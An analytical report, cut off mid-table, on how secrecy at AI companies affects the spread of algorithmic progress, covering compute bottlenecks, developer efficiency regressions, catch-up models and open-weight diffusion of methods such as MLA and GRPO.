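In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that everyone at their company had 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This would give the company 900 times as much thinking, while its compute kept growing at the usual rate. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports that the researchers guessed progress would be only 2 to 20 times faster. Most of them named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint, and one said there was already a backlog.

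With λ = 3/4 in the growth equation for ideas, 900 times the research effort would at first produce ideas about 164 times as fast. If the researchers' much lower guesses are right, more thinking without more compute increases research effort far less than proportionally. But the interviewers asked only five researchers, found through their own contacts, before the first reasoning models came out.

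They also thought that coding time, rather than compute, usually limits small experiments. An outsider can run many of these, but their results can mislead. One researcher pointed out that reinforcement learning from human feedback might do nothing for GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-3.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a company replaces one input with another when relative prices change. They used data on staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data comprised 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

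Their first model assumes that research progress depends on the total amount of research compute. It gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so when staff become 1% more expensive relative to compute, companies use about 2.6% more compute per employee. Researchers and compute would then be good substitutes, and clever researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. Their second model assumes that progress depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. This gives an elasticity of about zero, which means extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

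Secrecy would waste a lot of outside talent if the first model is right, but very little if the second is. The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year, because they had only one reported ratio, for OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong.

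### Methods that save more at larger scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* provides the best evidence that large developers get more out of new methods. Its comparison of transformers with the older LSTMs was part of a larger set of experiments. The researchers took a small modern transformer, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements had multipliers below 2. Multiplying these together with the multiplier for the switch from LSTMs gives a predicted combined multiplier of 21.7, but the measured one was only 7.9. Real methods evidently overlap, though less than in the made-up example with five groups of ideas.

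The researchers then trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending these trends to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives the following multipliers:

| Change | Multiplier at 2023 compute | Depends on scale? |
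|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | Yes |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | Yes |
| All the other improvements counted | 2.6 | No |
| Total | About 3,360 | Mostly |

At 10^16 FLOP, the total might be only about 20. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the finding as annual multipliers of 1.5 at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier, which compound to about 8 and 98 over five years.

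The figure of 352 depends on extending a trend across several orders of magnitude, and a small error in the trend's slope would change the figure a lot. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might also narrow the gap. Ho and colleagues found little sign of scale dependence in their own data. They estimated that the exponents in their scaling law, which describe how fast loss falls as models and datasets grow, had changed negligibly over time. But their data came from many papers whose models differed in many ways, which could easily hide such an effect. The controlled comparison is more convincing, at least at the sizes it covered.

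If methods do save more at larger scale, a leader's secrecy hurts small rivals less than large ones, though small ones can still lose a good deal. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with modest budgets catch up with the frontier, notes that their progress could slow substantially if frontier companies keep their improvements secret. In its model, these developers still catch up in the long run, provided that the field shares at least some progress.

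Scale dependence could also make methods harder to discover without a lot of compute, because a great idea may look mediocre in a small test. For example, Chinchilla's rule and Kaplan's give similar results at the sizes Kaplan's team tested and diverge above them, and DeepMind's experiments took about 10^23 FLOP, a third of what GPT-3 took to train. The transformer is a counterexample. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that all the experiments in the original transformer paper took 4×10^19 FLOP, less than a seven-thousandth of GPT-3's total. They ran on one machine with eight chips. The method whose advantage grows most with scale therefore took little compute to find, although the people who found it worked at Google.

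### Where the researchers work

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for lower prices in China, the American salaries are still around twice as high. Epoch AI suspects that the pay gap partly explains why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

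The leading labs also compete for the same people. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes companies paying repeatedly to recruit or keep the same small group of researchers, whose departures interrupt projects. If these few researchers matter so much, the thousands elsewhere might add little even with full access to the leading labs' methods.

High pay shows where talented researchers go, but not what they could have done elsewhere. Their concentration at AI companies is partly an effect of secrecy, because a researcher who wants to learn how the best models are made has to join a company that makes them. If companies had published more, some of these researchers might have done comparable work outside them. The concentration of talent is therefore poor evidence that secrecy is harmless.

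Having less compute can even be useful. Epoch AI says a failed idea wastes more compute in a larger training run, so the leaders may stick to methods they trust, while developers with less compute have good reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it. Its two examples, both from DeepSeek, are a design that reduces the memory a model needs while running and a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute. Epoch AI still expects the companies with the most compute to make more of the discoveries.

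### Paying for research with secrets

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued that companies do too little research when rivals can use the results without paying. Applying this to AI, Epoch AI argues that the leading companies would have less reason to run experiments if rivals could avoid the cost by copying the results. Research costs are already the main reason AI companies don't make a profit. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors pay for most of the labs' spending. Research budgets therefore depend on what investors expect the companies to earn later, and a company that published everything might find it harder to convince investors of its future earnings.

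But a company still benefits from its own discoveries even if rivals copy them. Suppose a developer is about to spend $10 billion on training and finds a method with a multiplier of 1.25. It can now get the same model for $8 billion. If the research cost $500 million, it was worth doing even if every rival copied the result. A developer with a training budget of $100 million would save only $20 million, so it would not have funded the research. The concentration of compute therefore weakens the incentive argument, because the companies that spend the most on training have the most to gain from their own improvements.

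This example leaves out competition, which may force companies to pass the savings on to customers if they all get the cheaper method. Companies also tend to use a better method to build a better model, and they lose that advantage if rivals do the same. Whitfill and Wu quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has said that a temporary lead could become durable because AI systems can eventually help make smarter AI systems. Anyone who believes that will value even a few months of secrecy very highly.

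Companies that share may also learn from others that do. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology increase their research by 10%. Firms therefore seem to gain from each other's research, at least in the industries studied. Nobody has measured how much AI companies would cut their research if they had to publish more. Google paid for the research behind the transformer and then published it, but that project cost almost nothing compared with today's budgets.

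### Ideas that came from outside

Leading developers have adopted many ideas from people who don't work for them. Barnett traced 36 innovations used to train two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, to the papers that introduced them. Seven came from academia.

Two of these seven were used in both models. Byte-pair encoding, a method of splitting text into tokens, came from British academics in 2015, who used hardware about 2% as fast as a single H100, a chip that AI companies now use by the thousand. AdamW, a method of adjusting a model's parameters during training, came from German academics in 2017. A third, FlashAttention, came from American academics in 2022 and was used in Llama 3. It makes better use of the chip when computing attention, the step in which a transformer relates each token to the others.

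Their effects on algorithmic progress were mostly modest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a multiplier of about 1.7 for better tokenisation, and its own experiments found one below 2 for the choice of optimiser, the category that includes AdamW. FlashAttention saves time and energy but not FLOP, so it doesn't count as algorithmic progress in the strict sense. Data may have contributed more. DataComp-LM, an academic project that supplied another of the seven, claims a tenfold efficiency gain for its training dataset, although most earlier web datasets were within a factor of three of each other.

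Academics produced seven of the 36 innovations, or 19%. If secrecy cost them a third of their useful output, the share American biochemists lost after 1914, and every innovation counted equally, the field would lose about 6% of its innovations. The loss is probably smaller for the leading companies, since Barnett could include only published methods and so missed whatever closed developers invented for themselves. He also counted only the compute used in the paper that introduced each idea, and a large company often then had to show that the idea worked in a large model.

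Contributing also takes more compute than it used to. Barnett estimates that half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with eight H100s, or with no more compute than GPT-2 took to train. But among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. Seven of the eight innovations dated 2024 took more than 6×10^22 FLOP, and only one of the eight was academic. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP. Academics would then contribute less even if every company published everything.

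Academic contributions also depended on earlier disclosure. Nobody outside Google could have written FlashAttention if Google had kept the transformer secret. No catalogue includes the improvements that outsiders never make because they don't know what there is to improve. The loss from secrecy would also take years to appear, so the many outside ideas in 2024 models partly reflect what companies published before 2020.

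### Closed questions and missing checks

Reinforcement learning is one area that outsiders can no longer easily study. Developers use it to train reasoning models, and how much it improves with more compute is among the most valuable things a rival could learn. Cunningham and colleagues report that its scaling laws remain largely unpublished, while the basic public rule for training is still the Chinchilla scaling law from 2022. An academic with a good idea for making reinforcement learning more efficient would first have to work out what several companies already know, with far less compute than they have.

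Many academics can't count on access even to the finished models. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes researchers at poorer universities who rely on free versions of commercial systems, which the companies can slow down, restrict or withdraw. It also argues that closed models make results harder to validate. The paper is about science in general, and few of these researchers would have found a compute multiplier. But validation matters for algorithmic progress too, as the correction of Kaplan's scaling law showed.

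*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a 2025 study that found very little difference between SGD and Adam for training transformers once SGD had the right settings. SGD is an older and simpler method of adjusting parameters, and Adam is the method that AdamW modifies. Researchers had also long believed that SGD was inherently worse for transformers. A company working alone might never have tried the settings that showed otherwise.

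Companies have strong reasons to check their work before an expensive training run, and several rival labs may independently test the same belief. The errors most likely to persist are those that waste compute without causing an obvious failure, such as making GPT-3 too large.

### AI systems as researchers

All of this could change as AI systems do more of the research. Anthropic reports that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include people at OpenAI and Anthropic. Once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one frontier developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least a few million researchers, compared with the thousands the leading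 companies now employ.

A company that grew by adding AI workers instead of people would have far more research to keep secret but no more employees who could leave with it. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI workforce would mean far fewer people know what a company is doing. The post presents this as a problem for oversight by boards, journalists and regulators, but the same reasoning suggests that training methods would stay secret for longer.

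A made-up example shows roughly how much longer. Suppose 200 people at a company understand a method, and each has a 10% chance of moving to a rival in any given year. The first of them would leave after about 17 days on average. If only ten people understand it, because AI systems ran the experiments, the average wait would be about 11 months. Under the earlier formula for a chain of advances, if each step takes six months of work and half of the steps depend on a rival, lengthening the lag from four months to 11 would reduce progress from 75% to 52% of its no-lag rate.

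Outsiders can share in the extra research only if companies release the models that do it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that in a winner-takes-all market, a company might have no incentive to release its most capable systems until it has a clear winner. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep research-capable models to themselves, and 20% expected a public release. But interviewees also mentioned pressures against secrecy, such as the need to earn money from the models, employees who leak milestones, and a culture of boasting about capabilities.

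If companies do sell such models, AI labour could help outsiders a good deal by speeding up coding, the bottleneck in the small experiments they can afford. Rivals could also use their own AI researchers to rediscover a secret method in much less than 11 months. An AI workforce also leaves detailed records of its experiments, so someone who stole the files might learn more than a rival could by hiring away one employee.

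*AI-enabled coups* argues that once AI surpasses human experts at AI research, the leading project could make much faster algorithmic progress than its rivals and gain a huge advantage. Epoch AI makes the milder prediction that AI-run research could widen the gap between developers even if the gap in compute stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities has recently made AI research about 9% more productive. In their model, that figure would have to be at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or compute, although they think it has been rising.

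Compute may also limit how far the leader can get ahead. If Whitfill and Wu's second model is right, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for the same chips. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed, because nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow as the largest models do. If experiments can stay small, a secretive leader could add to the pooled stock of methods faster than the whole field does today, while the median developer fell further behind.

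## How much efficiency is private to one developer

If a company has better methods than its rivals, its models should score higher than rivals' models of the same date and training compute. Mertens and colleagues looked for such differences among 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They found large differences, but the largest were for Nvidia and Microsoft, and Nvidia has published the method behind some of its small models. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are very imprecise.

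### From test scores to compute multipliers

The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Most of the models are open-weight ones from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Mertens and colleagues fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β · log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is a model's score as a fraction, corrected for lucky guesses, and C is its training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 at a score of 50% and rises without limit as the score approaches 100%. The term δ depends on which of three periods the model came out in, ν depends on its developer, and ε is whatever remains for that model. The estimate of β is 0.789, which is how much the log-odds rise with ten times as much compute. That would take a model from a score of 30% to about 49%.

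A period or developer effect can be expressed as a compute multiplier, M, which is the factor by which compute would have to increase to raise the score equally. For a period effect δ, solving β · log₁₀(M) = δ gives M = 10^(δ/β). Between the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) and the last (July 2024 to March 2025), log-odds at the same compute rose by 0.692. With β = 0.789, shared progress therefore cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5.

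The same formula gives each major developer's multiplier relative to small developers:

| Developer | Coefficient | Standard error | Compute multiplier | Range within one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61 | 50 to 76 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 60 | 47 to 78 |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 | 14 to 36 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 | 1.5 to 120 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 | 1.4 to 79 |
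| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9 | 1.3 to 60 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7 | 3.9 to 13 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6 | 3.5 to 11 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 5 | 2.1 to 11 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 | 1.2 to 4.4 |

Models from the same company also differ a great deal in efficiency. After the adjustment for date and developer, a major developer's model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. Some of this spread comes from models that specialise in something other than answering exam questions. Some may also be proprietary advantage, because ν is a single average for the whole period. If OpenAI discovered an important method in 2024, its later models would be more efficient than that average, and the regression would put the difference in ε.

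### The frontier and small models

At the frontier, compute explains most of the performance. Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute 77% of the score of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% of the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. The score rose from 30.2% for Llama 2 70B to 84.6% for GPT-4.5, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the two companies 0.3. These gains were partly offset by a loss of 1.3 because GPT-4.5 seems inefficient by OpenAI's standards.

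Compute dominates largely because, by the study's figures, it grew about 5,000-fold between these two models, which would outweigh almost any improvement in methods. If it had grown only 7.5-fold, compute and shared progress would have contributed equally. Compute's high share therefore doesn't prove that methods, secret or not, matter little to the frontier. Mertens and colleagues expect frontier progress to slow, and to depend more on methods, if developers can't keep increasing compute so quickly.

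Methods matter more for small models. Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15%. Google's Flan-UL2 did so with 10^23.1 FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did slightly better with 10^21.4, a fiftieth as much. The reduction in compute alone would have lowered the score by 1.4 in log-odds. Shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the companies added 0.8, so private and shared gains were about equally important.

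### The most secretive developers

The standard errors for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are almost as large as their estimated effects. The 95% confidence interval for OpenAI runs from a fifth as efficient as a small developer to about 550 times as efficient. Much of this uncertainty probably comes from the size of these companies' models. How much of OpenAI's high scores the regression attributes to its enormous compute depends on β, and a small error in β matters a lot when applied across several orders of magnitude. These companies may also have very few models in the data. Mertens and colleagues included them because they are well known, while the other seven each had to have more than three models.

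The small standard errors at the top of the table may be misleading. Mertens and colleagues grouped the errors by developer, which tends to understate the uncertainty of an effect that belongs to only one group.

The estimates also depend heavily on which models are included. In the full sample, OpenAI is only about 2.2 times as efficient as Meta, which released its model weights. When Mertens and colleagues reran the regression on the 61 highest-compute models from major developers, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had the three highest coefficients, and OpenAI was about 31 times as efficient as Meta. One reason for the larger gap is that β falls to 0.467 in this group, so it takes much more compute to make up the same difference in scores. At Ho and colleagues' rate of progress, a factor of 2.2 is about nine months of work and a factor of 31 is more than three years, so the study barely constrains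 the size of the leaders' private advantage.

The comparison group is also a problem, because many developers fine-tune a model that somebody else trained. Only 211 base models underlie 770 of the leaderboard's models. If a small company fine-tunes one of Meta's models, the regression counts Meta's training compute but attributes the model's efficiency to the small company. The major developers' lead over small developers that had to train from scratch could therefore be larger than the table shows.

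### Uncertain compute figures

OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4.5. For 16 models, Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates from the *Models Table*, an online catalogue that lists GPT-4.5 at 5.4 trillion parameters. They put its training compute at about 4×10^27 FLOP.

That is almost certainly too high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second at the usual 16-bit precision, so even 100,000 chips running at full speed for 165 days would do only 1.4×10^27 FLOP. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, the total would be about 1.2×10^26 to 5.7×10^26 FLOP. Compute would then explain roughly 70% to 90% of the frontier's gain in log-odds, rather than over 100%, and most of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency could disappear.

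Epoch AI's list of large models gives a still lower estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, 6.4×10^25 FLOP, but Epoch inferred it from the model's test scores. That method has been off by an average factor of 2.2 for models with known compute. It also can't be used to measure efficiency, because it assumes that the model uses compute about as efficiently as comparable models do.

Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 16 estimated models and again found that compute mattered most at the frontier. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, for which they used 10^25.8 FLOP, a figure that also looks too high. DeepSeek's technical report says that V3 has 671 billion parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 10^25.8 FLOP by the usual formula. But V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so its training took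 only about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, an eighteenth of the study's figure.

V3's score is 1.8 higher in log-odds than Llama 2 70B's. Extra compute explains 1.5 of that difference with the study's figure, but only about 0.5 with the corrected one, if β stays the same. The error in the study's figure may also be why DeepSeek ranks last in the efficiency table.

### Efficient but not secret

A developer effect measures what one company does better than others, whether or not it keeps the method secret. For example, Nvidia published its method for making Minitron in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024). The company removed parts of a 15-billion-parameter model and trained what was left to imitate the original. Anyone could read the paper, but only developers that already had a good large model could start from their own.

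Minitron's fiftyfold saving over Flan-UL2 also depends on leaving out the compute used to train the original model. The paper's figures imply that training this 15-billion-parameter model took roughly 3.7×10^23 FLOP, about 150 times as much as the final training of the 4-billion-parameter one and almost three times as much as Flan-UL2.

Nvidia later applied the method to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. According to *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), Nvidia halved the model's size and retrained it on 94 billion tokens, while Meta had trained the original on 15 trillion. In such a case, a regression can attribute to one company an efficiency that depended on another company's compute.

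Some of the differences may come from preparing for the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models on MMLU, the older test from which MMLU-Pro derives, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. At equal compute, models from after November 2023 scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones. After the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, including about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, the newer models' advantage disappeared.

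The gaps between developers shrank too. Before the extra training, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 clearly beat Llama 2 and Pythia, a family of models from the non-profit EleutherAI. Afterwards all three followed nearly the same trend. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar effects on MMLU-Pro, so both the developer effects and the shared progress in the regression probably include some familiarity with exam questions. That familiarity is unlikely to stay private to one developer, because practising for a test takes very little compute.

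Mertens and colleagues also excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, from the regression because the data don't include the compute such models use while answering. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the training methods behind these models let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the compute for the main training run, though that figure is rough and varies between tests. A roughly tenfold saving that began at one secretive company may well have been the most valuable private advantage of the period, and the main estimates omit it. When Mertens and colleagues put the ten models back in, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale remained the biggest factor.

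### How much progress was shared

The estimate of shared progress is no more certain than the estimates for single developers. The coefficient for the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024, is 0.702, slightly higher than the 0.692 for the last period, so all of the measured progress came between the first period and the second. The standard errors, 0.182 and 0.128, are large enough that a moderate gain between the second period and the last could have gone undetected.

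The result also changes with the sample:

| Models | Number | β | Last-period coefficient | Standard error | Shared multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 0.789 | 0.692 | 0.128 | 7.5 |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 | 0.307 | 0.230 | 2.2 |
| Major developers, less compute | 61 | 1.096 | 0.257 | 0.468 | 1.7 |
| Major developers, more compute | 61 | 0.467 | 0.799 | 0.271 | 51 |

The two middle estimates could easily be due to chance. The estimate of 51 is statistically significant, but it comes from dividing by a low β, and errors in the compute figures for closed models could have made β too low.

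Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' work suggests that the sudden rise and the flat stretch after it could come from a one-time improvement in models' skill at answering test questions. They chose November 2023 as their dividing line because around then developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding question-and-answer data to the main training text. The regression's second period starts a month earlier. A real advance that spread quickly in late 2023 could also produce the pattern in the coefficients.

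*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also found that, for most tasks, the estimated best score a developer could expect to reach with a given amount of compute changed little over time. Mathematics was a notable exception. Mertens and colleagues likewise found more shared progress on a maths test than on MMLU-Pro, with a multiplier of 11.

Shared progress in this sense doesn't require disclosure. If ten companies each discovered the data filter used by Alder, the imaginary developer, and kept it private, all their models would improve at about the same time and the regression would count the gain as shared. The multiplier of 7.5 therefore doesn't measure how much knowledge still passes between companies.

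### Catching up with a secretive leader

Even a developer that falls far behind in efficiency might end up with nearly the same test scores. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, showed this with a simple model based on a scaling law:

L = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

L is the loss, which no amount of compute can push below 1.7, and C is effective compute. A leader and a follower each start with a training budget of $1,000, which buys about 10^20 FLOP. Each year, cheaper hardware gives both 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and shared algorithmic progress multiplies their efficiency by 2.8. The leader's budget also grows about 3.6-fold a year, while the follower's stays at $1,000. As a result, effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year for the follower and 14-fold for the leader.

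The gap in loss widens for a little over three years and then shrinks. By then the leader's loss is so close to the floor of 1.7 that even 14 times as much effective compute barely lowers it, while the follower's loss slowly approaches the same floor. The follower therefore catches up in loss without learning the leader's secrets.

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, which extends this model, a leader's secrecy slows the growth of the follower's effective compute, but that growth is still exponential, so the loss still approaches the floor. The wait can be very long, however. The table applies the 2025 equation to three rates of shared progress, with the leader's growth fixed at 14-fold a year:

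| Shared algorithmic progress per year | Largest gap in loss | Time until the gap shrinks to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | 0.20 | 13 years |
| 1.4-fold | 0.40 | 27 years |
| None | 0.55 | 54 years |

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* limits the result to cases where shared progress stays above zero. The equations don't require this, as the last row shows, because cheaper hardware keeps helping the follower. But the calculation assumes that hardware improves at the same rate for half a century, which is not guaranteed.

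All of this depends on measuring performance on a scale with a limit, such as loss or a test score out of 100. On a scale without a limit, the leader can stay ahead forever. One such scale is the time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human if the model completes it half the time. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, which uses slightly different growth rates, the follower moves along the leader's path at about 55% of the leader's speed and is about four and a half years behind after ten years. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, as it has in the past, the leader can then handle tasks about 200 times as long as the follower can. If secrecy cut shared progress from 2.8-fold to 1.4-fold a year and the leader kept its pace, the follower would be more than seven years behind after the same ten years.

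The data so far don't settle which picture is more realistic. Gundlach and colleagues found that models at a fixed low price were getting closer to the best models on MMLU-Pro, but the gap for models of a fixed size seemed to be constant or growing. The researchers are also unsure whether their model applies to systems trained with reinforcement learning or synthetic data, since such systems can go beyond imitating human text and may have no comparable floor.

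The model also takes the rate of shared progress as given. If secrecy slowed discovery for everyone, the leader would also improve more slowly, and the follower might catch up sooner, though the field as a whole would be worse off.

Even a small remaining gap can be valuable. If customers give contracts to the developer whose model scores highest, the leader wins them all, however narrow its lead. A company could therefore have good commercial reasons to keep its methods secret long after most users have stopped noticing the difference.

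## Open-weight developers as a route of diffusion

Three Chinese companies near the frontier, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, publish the weights of their best models, usually with a technical report. Other developers have built DeepSeek's methods into their own models, so useful knowledge does spread this way. It is harder to tell how much of the leading labs' knowledge has spread, because the usual measurements compare what models can do rather than what developers know.

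### What a release passes on

People need to know how a model's weights fit together to run it, so an open-weight release always reveals the architecture, including the number of layers and the type of attention, but not how the developer trained the model.

A model's technical report may supply some of the training recipe. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3 gives the number of training tokens and the learning rates, and puts the cost of training at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs. It describes the final training run but includes little about what DeepSeek tried and abandoned. Developers also usually keep their training data private, according to Mozilla's survey of open releases.

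In 2022 the researcher Ben Cottier estimated how much each kind of disclosure had helped developers trying to match GPT-3. He thought that OpenAI's published training settings saved them about 8% of the compute needed to replicate the model, with a 90% range of 1% to 20%. He also thought that publishing the training code would have saved EleutherAI, whose contributors were mostly part-time, about two months, but Meta only two weeks. These are informed guesses, but a well-staffed company would plausibly gain less from code it could write itself.

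Cottier also doubted that open weights had sped up the leading developers much. The first open models comparable to GPT-3 came out about two years after it, when Google and DeepMind already had better ones. Weights are more useful to people who would never train a large model from scratch. AI Singapore, for instance, adapted Alibaba's Qwen to Southeast Asian languages, according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Adapting a model this way spreads its capabilities, but people don't necessarily learn from it how to produce a better one.

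### Multi-head latent attention

DeepSeek's May 2024 report on V2 introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA), which reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. To produce each new token, a transformer uses a key and a value for every earlier token. The key helps determine how relevant that token is, and the value carries its content. Models keep these lists of numbers in memory to avoid recomputing them, and in a long conversation they can fill the memory of several chips.

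MLA stores a compressed version instead. It multiplies a token's internal representation, h, by a matrix that shrinks it to a short vector, c. Two other matrices can turn c back into keys and values:

c = W_D · h,  k = W_K · c,  v = W_V · c

The model can measure a token's relevance without rebuilding its key. It does this by multiplying the current token's query, q, by the key, W_K · c, where c is the stored vector. Since qᵀ(W_K · c) equals (W_Kᵀ · q)ᵀc, the model can transform the query once and compare it directly with the stored vectors. Many models record a token's position by rotating its key, which would break this shortcut, so DeepSeek keeps the position in a small separate key.

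In V3, ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer (128 attention heads, each with a key and a value of 128 numbers), while MLA stores 576. Over 61 layers and 100,000 tokens, at two bytes per number, MLA needs about 7 gigabytes instead of 400. But few developers still used ordinary attention in large models. Meta's Llama 3 already shared keys and values among groups of heads, which reduces the total to 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, so MLA's advantage over common practice was closer to a factor of 3.6.

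Like FlashAttention, MLA mainly saves memory rather than FLOP, so it isn't algorithmic progress in the strict sense. It still matters for training reasoning models, which learn by writing very long answers.

Moonshot and Z.ai both adopted MLA after DeepSeek published a full description of it, but each still needed to run its own experiments. Moonshot used MLA in Kimi K2 in July 2025, 14 months after DeepSeek published it. Moonshot tested how many attention heads the design needed and found that doubling the number from 64 to 128 improved the loss by only about 1% but required 83% more computation to run the model on long texts. It kept 64 and published the comparison. Z.ai switched to MLA in GLM-5 in February 2026. In its first tests, MLA did worse than the method Z.ai already used, and Z.ai had to change how it applied Muon, the training method from the NanoGPT Speedrun, to close the gap.

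### GRPO

DeepSeek introduced its other widely adopted method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that earned high rewards. Training needs a baseline because the model has less to learn from a correct answer to an easy question than from a correct answer to a hard one. The standard method, PPO, gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that predicts the reward and is often as large as the model being trained.

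GRPO gets the baseline from the model's other attempts. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right. The right answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three answers are right, each right answer gets only +0.58.

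For a model with N parameters, each token takes roughly 2N operations to generate, 2N to compare with an earlier copy of the model and 6N to learn from. A value model of the same size adds 2N for its predictions and 6N for its own training, so dropping it cuts the total from 18N to 10N, or by about 44%. The saving in time is smaller, because chips are much less efficient at generating text than at processing it.

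In the original paper, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH test from 46.8% to 51.7%. Alibaba used it within seven months to train a set of mathematical models. It became much more popular after January 2025, when DeepSeek showed with R1 that the method worked on a large reasoning model. The French developer Mistral then used a modified version for its first reasoning model, Magistral. DeepSeek had disclosed the method almost a year before R1, so rivals apparently cared as much about proof that it worked at scale as about the published description.

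Other researchers also found flaws in GRPO. If all the model's answers to a question are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. In March 2025 ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO, a variant that skips such questions and makes several other changes. Trained with DAPO, one of Alibaba's open models scored 50 on a mathematics competition. DeepSeek had scored 47 with the same starting model and twice as many training steps. The researchers could do this work because DeepSeek had published GRPO and Alibaba had published the model's weights.

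### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI has measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones using its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests. Governments have run their own tests through AISI and CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports AISI's results. An independent analysis, *how far behind are open models*, compared open and closed models on 17 tests.

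| Source | Date | Models or period | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
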